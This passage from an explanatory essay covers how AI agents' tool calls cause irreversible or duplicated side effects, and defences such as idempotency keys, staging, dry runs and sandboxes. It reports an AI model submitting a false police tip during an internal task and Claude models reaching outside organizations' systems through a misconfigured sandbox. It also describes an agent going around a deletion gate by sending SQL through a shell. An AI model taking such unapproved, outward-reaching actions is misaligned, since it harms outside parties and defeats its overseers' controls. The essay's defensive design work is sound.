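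The third example involves another person. A company sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on it, perhaps by ordering materials. The withdrawal succeeds, but the materials are still on their way. No call by the agent directly caused that order, so the agent has nothing to cancel. In a contaminated effect, by contrast, the dependent action is the agent's own. For example, an agent might reserve a meeting room, send invitations that name it, and then release the room. The agent can at least send corrections to those guests.

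### Four limits

A program that runs an agent can add retries, cancellations and checks. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what such a program can guarantee if the tools expose only the call. They argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later.

- After a call with an unknown outcome, the program can't both finish the task and rule out a wrong result, unless the tool can establish what happened. Waiting is safe, but the task then stays unfinished.
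- If two agents independently cause irreversible effects and the order matters, the program has no general way to repair the result. It can only prevent the conflict by making one agent wait.
- Once somebody outside has seen an effect and reacted, cancelling the effect doesn't cancel the reaction. The program can only control when the effect becomes visible.
- The program can't release several irreversible effects through different tools on an all-or-nothing basis. If it crashes after buying a non-refundable flight and before buying a non-refundable hotel room, it has half a trip. To avoid this, both sellers would have to promise that they can complete the sale, then wait for a signal to do so.

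These limits apply even to a perfect model with a perfect checker, so the tools themselves have to address them. MCP's annotations don't fully express any of the capabilities in the table above. For example, `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but it can't include a key that identifies the original request. In November 2025, MCP added experimental "tasks", where the server returns a handle that the agent can use to check on a long-running call. This helps with unknown outcomes, but if the reply containing the handle is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the server created the task.

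### Late and partial results

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a partial remedy in a simulated office. They call a tool atomic if its reply accurately reports how the state changed. Their simulator made tools non-atomic in four ways: a call timed out after the server had received it, a change took time to become visible, only part of a change went through, or another program changed the record first.

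One task was to create a customer, activate the account and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The ordinary agent had instructions to retry failed calls directly, without checking anything. The other agent used a wrapper, a program around each tool that checked after an unclear reply whether the intended result was already there. The wrapper retried only if the result was missing, and it sent the same idempotency key with each attempt so that the service could recognize a repeated request. The same small Gemini model drove both agents, with 25 runs for each combination:

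| Task | Faults | Success: direct retry | Success: wrapper | Runs with duplicates: direct retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | few | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | some | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | many | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | few | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | some | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
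| Record invoice | many | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison makes the wrapper look better than it should, because few developers would tell an agent to retry payments or messages blindly. But the invoice rows show that a high success rate can miss duplicated actions. With many faults, the ordinary agent recorded the invoice correctly in 96% of runs but duplicated some action in 76%.

The wrapper's results have the same gap. It scored 100% on the customer task with many faults, even though a fifth of those runs had duplicate messages, because the formal success condition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages. Like the declaration of `delete_customer` without its line about invoices, the condition covers only the intended change.

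In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues compared three agents on the customer task. The agent that retried directly created duplicates in about 42% of runs, the one that checked and then retried did so in about 28%, and the one that checked but never retried did so in about 20%. The last agent also had the highest success rate, around 80%. With so few runs, the order of the two checking agents may be due to chance, but the result suggests that checking first matters more than retrying.

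A check that only tests whether something exists can miss a partial result. For example, a test that an invoice row exists will pass even if the row has no amount in it. For Ada's assistant, the check has to compare the contents of the archived file with the original before the deletion goes ahead, because a file named after the second invoice could be incomplete.

Delayed results are harder because the check can be wrong. If an agent looks for a payment and doesn't find it, the payment may have failed, may still be running, or may have gone through without being visible yet. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores an agent's decision in all three situations. Retrying without a valid key causes a duplicate in two of them, while retrying with the original key is safe in all three. The paper also cites a proof by Li that checking alone can't solve this, because any agent that eventually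 retries when the action never happened will also retry when the action is late enough.

Li's experiments suggest that the problem affects strong models too. When the original action completed late, GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. The duplicates came from retries with a changed or missing key, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused one.

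As with version numbers, having the program attach the key is safer than leaving it to the model. In one RetryBench test, the instructions contained the valid key and a second, useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model running without step-by-step reasoning, recovered correctly in 39 of 40 cases when the useless key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models made no mistakes with either label.

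Keys also expire. The simulated service in RetryBench guarantees to keep them for 24 hours, after which the same key may no longer prevent a duplicate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes expiry in its test for whether a recovery step is allowed, along with the timing of authorizations and any effects left over from earlier attempts.

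A precondition against repeating work also helps. When Zheng and colleagues removed only this condition from the full set, the checker let through unsafe writes in 25% of the hazardous cases with unclear outcomes and 25% of those with delayed visibility. Partial effects got past the checker only when the researchers also removed a data integrity condition, so overlapping conditions can make up for each other's gaps.

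### Tools that can do anything

All the tools so far do one kind of thing. A shell runs any command, a code runner executes any program, and a browser can press any button on any website. Their effects depend almost entirely on what the agent puts in. An honest declaration for a shell would be:

```
run_command(text)
    requires   nothing in particular
    writes     anything this account can change or reach
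```

This footprint is correct but too broad to be useful, like one that covers the whole live database. If the shell can reach the database, the checker would have to reject any plan that uses the shell while an unarchived invoice exists, even if the command only lists a folder's files.

A checker could try to read the command instead. It can easily recognize a short list of commands that only display information, and let those through. But no program can work out in every case what another program will do, and agents often write hundred-line scripts or download other people's code. Althoubi's command checker, described earlier, tests only whether a command can run.

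A general-purpose tool also weakens the checks on the other tools. Suppose the company's gate on `delete_customer` reliably stops the one-call plan. If the assistant also has a shell with the database password, it can send the same deletion as an SQL command, and the gate never runs. An agent might do this without bad intent, because the first attempt failed and the shell was another way to complete the task. The company therefore has to keep the password away from the shell or give the shell a database account that can't delete anything.

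### A false tip to the police

An incident on July 18, 2026, shows what this means for a browser. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an internal Anthropic assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

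Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. In a worse outcome, detectives might have spent days on the tip, and a later apology wouldn't have given them that time back, just as withdrawing an offer doesn't cancel a supplier's order.

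The browser's developer could truthfully have declared the clicking tool destructive and open to the outside world. But the same declaration would cover a click on a search button or a cookie notice, so it would give no reason to stop at this click in particular. The developer can't declare the effects of each click separately, because they can't know what every button on the internet does.

The police could have described their own form:

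```
submit_tip(case, text)
    requires     the sender believes that the text is true
    adds         a tip about this case in the police records
    compensate   ask the police to disregard the tip
```

A checker can't look up what a sender believes, so it couldn't have found that the precondition was false. It could have stopped the call by checking the effect against a rule such as "create no records with an outside organization unless a person approves". Comparing the effect with the task would have been less reliable, because the task was to carry out example activities on webpages, and filling in a form is arguably one of them. The people who set the task presumably didn't want false police tips, but the goal they gave was incomplete, like the request to delete Ada.

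Few websites are likely to publish such declarations soon, but the web's protocol already roughly separates requests that read from requests that change something. By convention, a browser uses a GET request to fetch a page and usually a POST request to submit a form that changes something. A program between the browser and the internet could let GET requests through and hold POST requests to unapproved sites. This would probably have caught the tip. It would also hold many logins and harmless searches, and it would miss changes on sites that ignore the convention and make them through GET requests.

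Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports a broader measure: Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. That makes sense for tests, but an assistant that books travel or answers customers has to interact with outside systems and people.

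### Dry runs and quotes

If nobody can declare an effect in advance, the tool may be able to show it. A dry run goes through an action and reports what would change, but keeps none of the changes. For Ada, the company could run this on its database:

```sql
begin;
delete from customer where id = 'ada';
select id from invoice where id in ('inv1', 'inv2', 'inv3');
rollback;
```

The last line cancels the deletion. If the database cascades the deletion to the invoices, the query in the third line returns nothing. If the setting is `set null`, the query returns all three invoices, and if it is `restrict`, the deletion fails with an error. The assistant learns what would happen to the invoices even if nobody remembers the setting, and a wider query would also show changes made by triggers.

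A dry run covers only effects that the database can undo. If a trigger sends a message to the delivery company, the `rollback` doesn't undo that, so the dry run itself has a side effect. The result also applies only to the moment of the dry run, because a fourth invoice can still arrive before the real deletion.

A quote is the equivalent for a purchase. If the travel agent had asked for both prices first, it would have found the total of 1,600 euros before spending anything. The airline may raise its price between the quote and the booking, so a hold is better when the airline offers one. A hold reserves the seat at the quoted price for a limited time, then releases it automatically. Neither works in a negotiation, where an agent can only find out how the other side reacts to an offer by making it.

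If a site offers no dry run, an agent can use a model to predict what an action will do. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that simulates the page it would see after clicking "Purchase" and changes its plan if that page shows an error or an unwanted charge. A predicted page reading "Thank you for your tip" might have been enough to make a model reconsider. But the prediction is still a guess about someone else's website, and it is least reliable for the unusual consequences that a check most needs to find.

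### Holding effects back

An agent can also do the work but delay releasing its effects, which is called staging. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the state and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole sequence before releasing anything, so it can find problems that no single call reveals, such as an email containing data from a confidential file the agent read ten steps earlier.

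Staging would have kept the supplier's offer in the outbox until the company had decided, and held the police tip until somebody had read it. Ada's company could stage a deletion by hiding her record for thirty days before the database removes it. A clerk who noticed during that time that an invoice was missing could still recover it.

An action can't be held back when the next step needs its result. For example, an agent can't arrange an airport transfer for a flight whose booking is still in the outbox, because it has no confirmed arrival time. The fourth limit applies once the outbox opens, because the messages go out one by one and a crash can leave some of them unsent. Trofimov and Novikov compared six systems for running agents, including Cordon and Atomix, and found that none covered all eight anomalies or could control how outsiders react.

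### Cancelling effects afterward

Compensation lets an agent act now and cancel later. It suits bookings with free cancellation, and negotiations, where some effects have to reach other parties early. A useful declaration would state the compensating action, what it requires and what counts as success. For the hotel booking, that might be "`cancel_booking`, until 6 p.m. on the day before arrival, with a full refund".

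With this information, a checker could require a plan to take its irreversible steps last. It would accept a plan that books the hotel, confirms the total and then buys the flight, but reject one that buys the flight first. It could also detect when a plan would cancel after the deadline.

Compensation rarely restores the exact earlier state. A refund leaves two entries on a bank statement, and a correction doesn't make people forget the first email. Compensation can also fail, leaving the agent unsure of the outcome of both the compensating action and the original call. No compensating action is available for Ada's unarchived invoices.

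### Limits that the system enforces

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. It is the best answer for a shell or a code runner because it doesn't depend on predicting the command. If the sandbox allows writing only to one project folder and blocks the network, the footprint "this folder" is true for every command the agent can run. The checker can again assume that Ada's invoices stay unchanged.

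Many sandboxes also work on a temporary copy, which combines the limit with staging. To save time, *TomasuLLM* (2026) guesses an agent's next actions, runs them early in private copies and records what each one read and changed. It keeps a result only if the result still fits the real state when the action's turn comes. The recorded changes serve as a declaration made after the action runs but before anything becomes permanent, so a checker could test them against the company's rules at the same point.

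This works for files and local programs, but a payment or a police tip leaves the copy as soon as the agent sends it. *AOSpec* (2026), a similar system, excludes any action whose effects it can't isolate, and TomasuLLM makes such actions wait for their normal turn. A sandbox can only block or allow the connection for these actions, so a travel-booking agent could make either no bookings or bookings of any kind. Narrower permissions help, such as a virtual payment card with a limit of 1,500 euros. The card would have declined the second booking, whether flight or hotel, but the agent might still have been left with a non-refundable flight.

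A stated limit on what an agent can affect also has to be in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Like a wrong declaration, the false limit led anyone who relied on it to wrong conclusions about what the models' actions could affect. Unlike the missing line in a vendor's declaration, this error is easy to test for. Before each run, a short program inside the sandbox can try to open an outside website and write to a forbidden folder, and the run should start only if both attempts fail.
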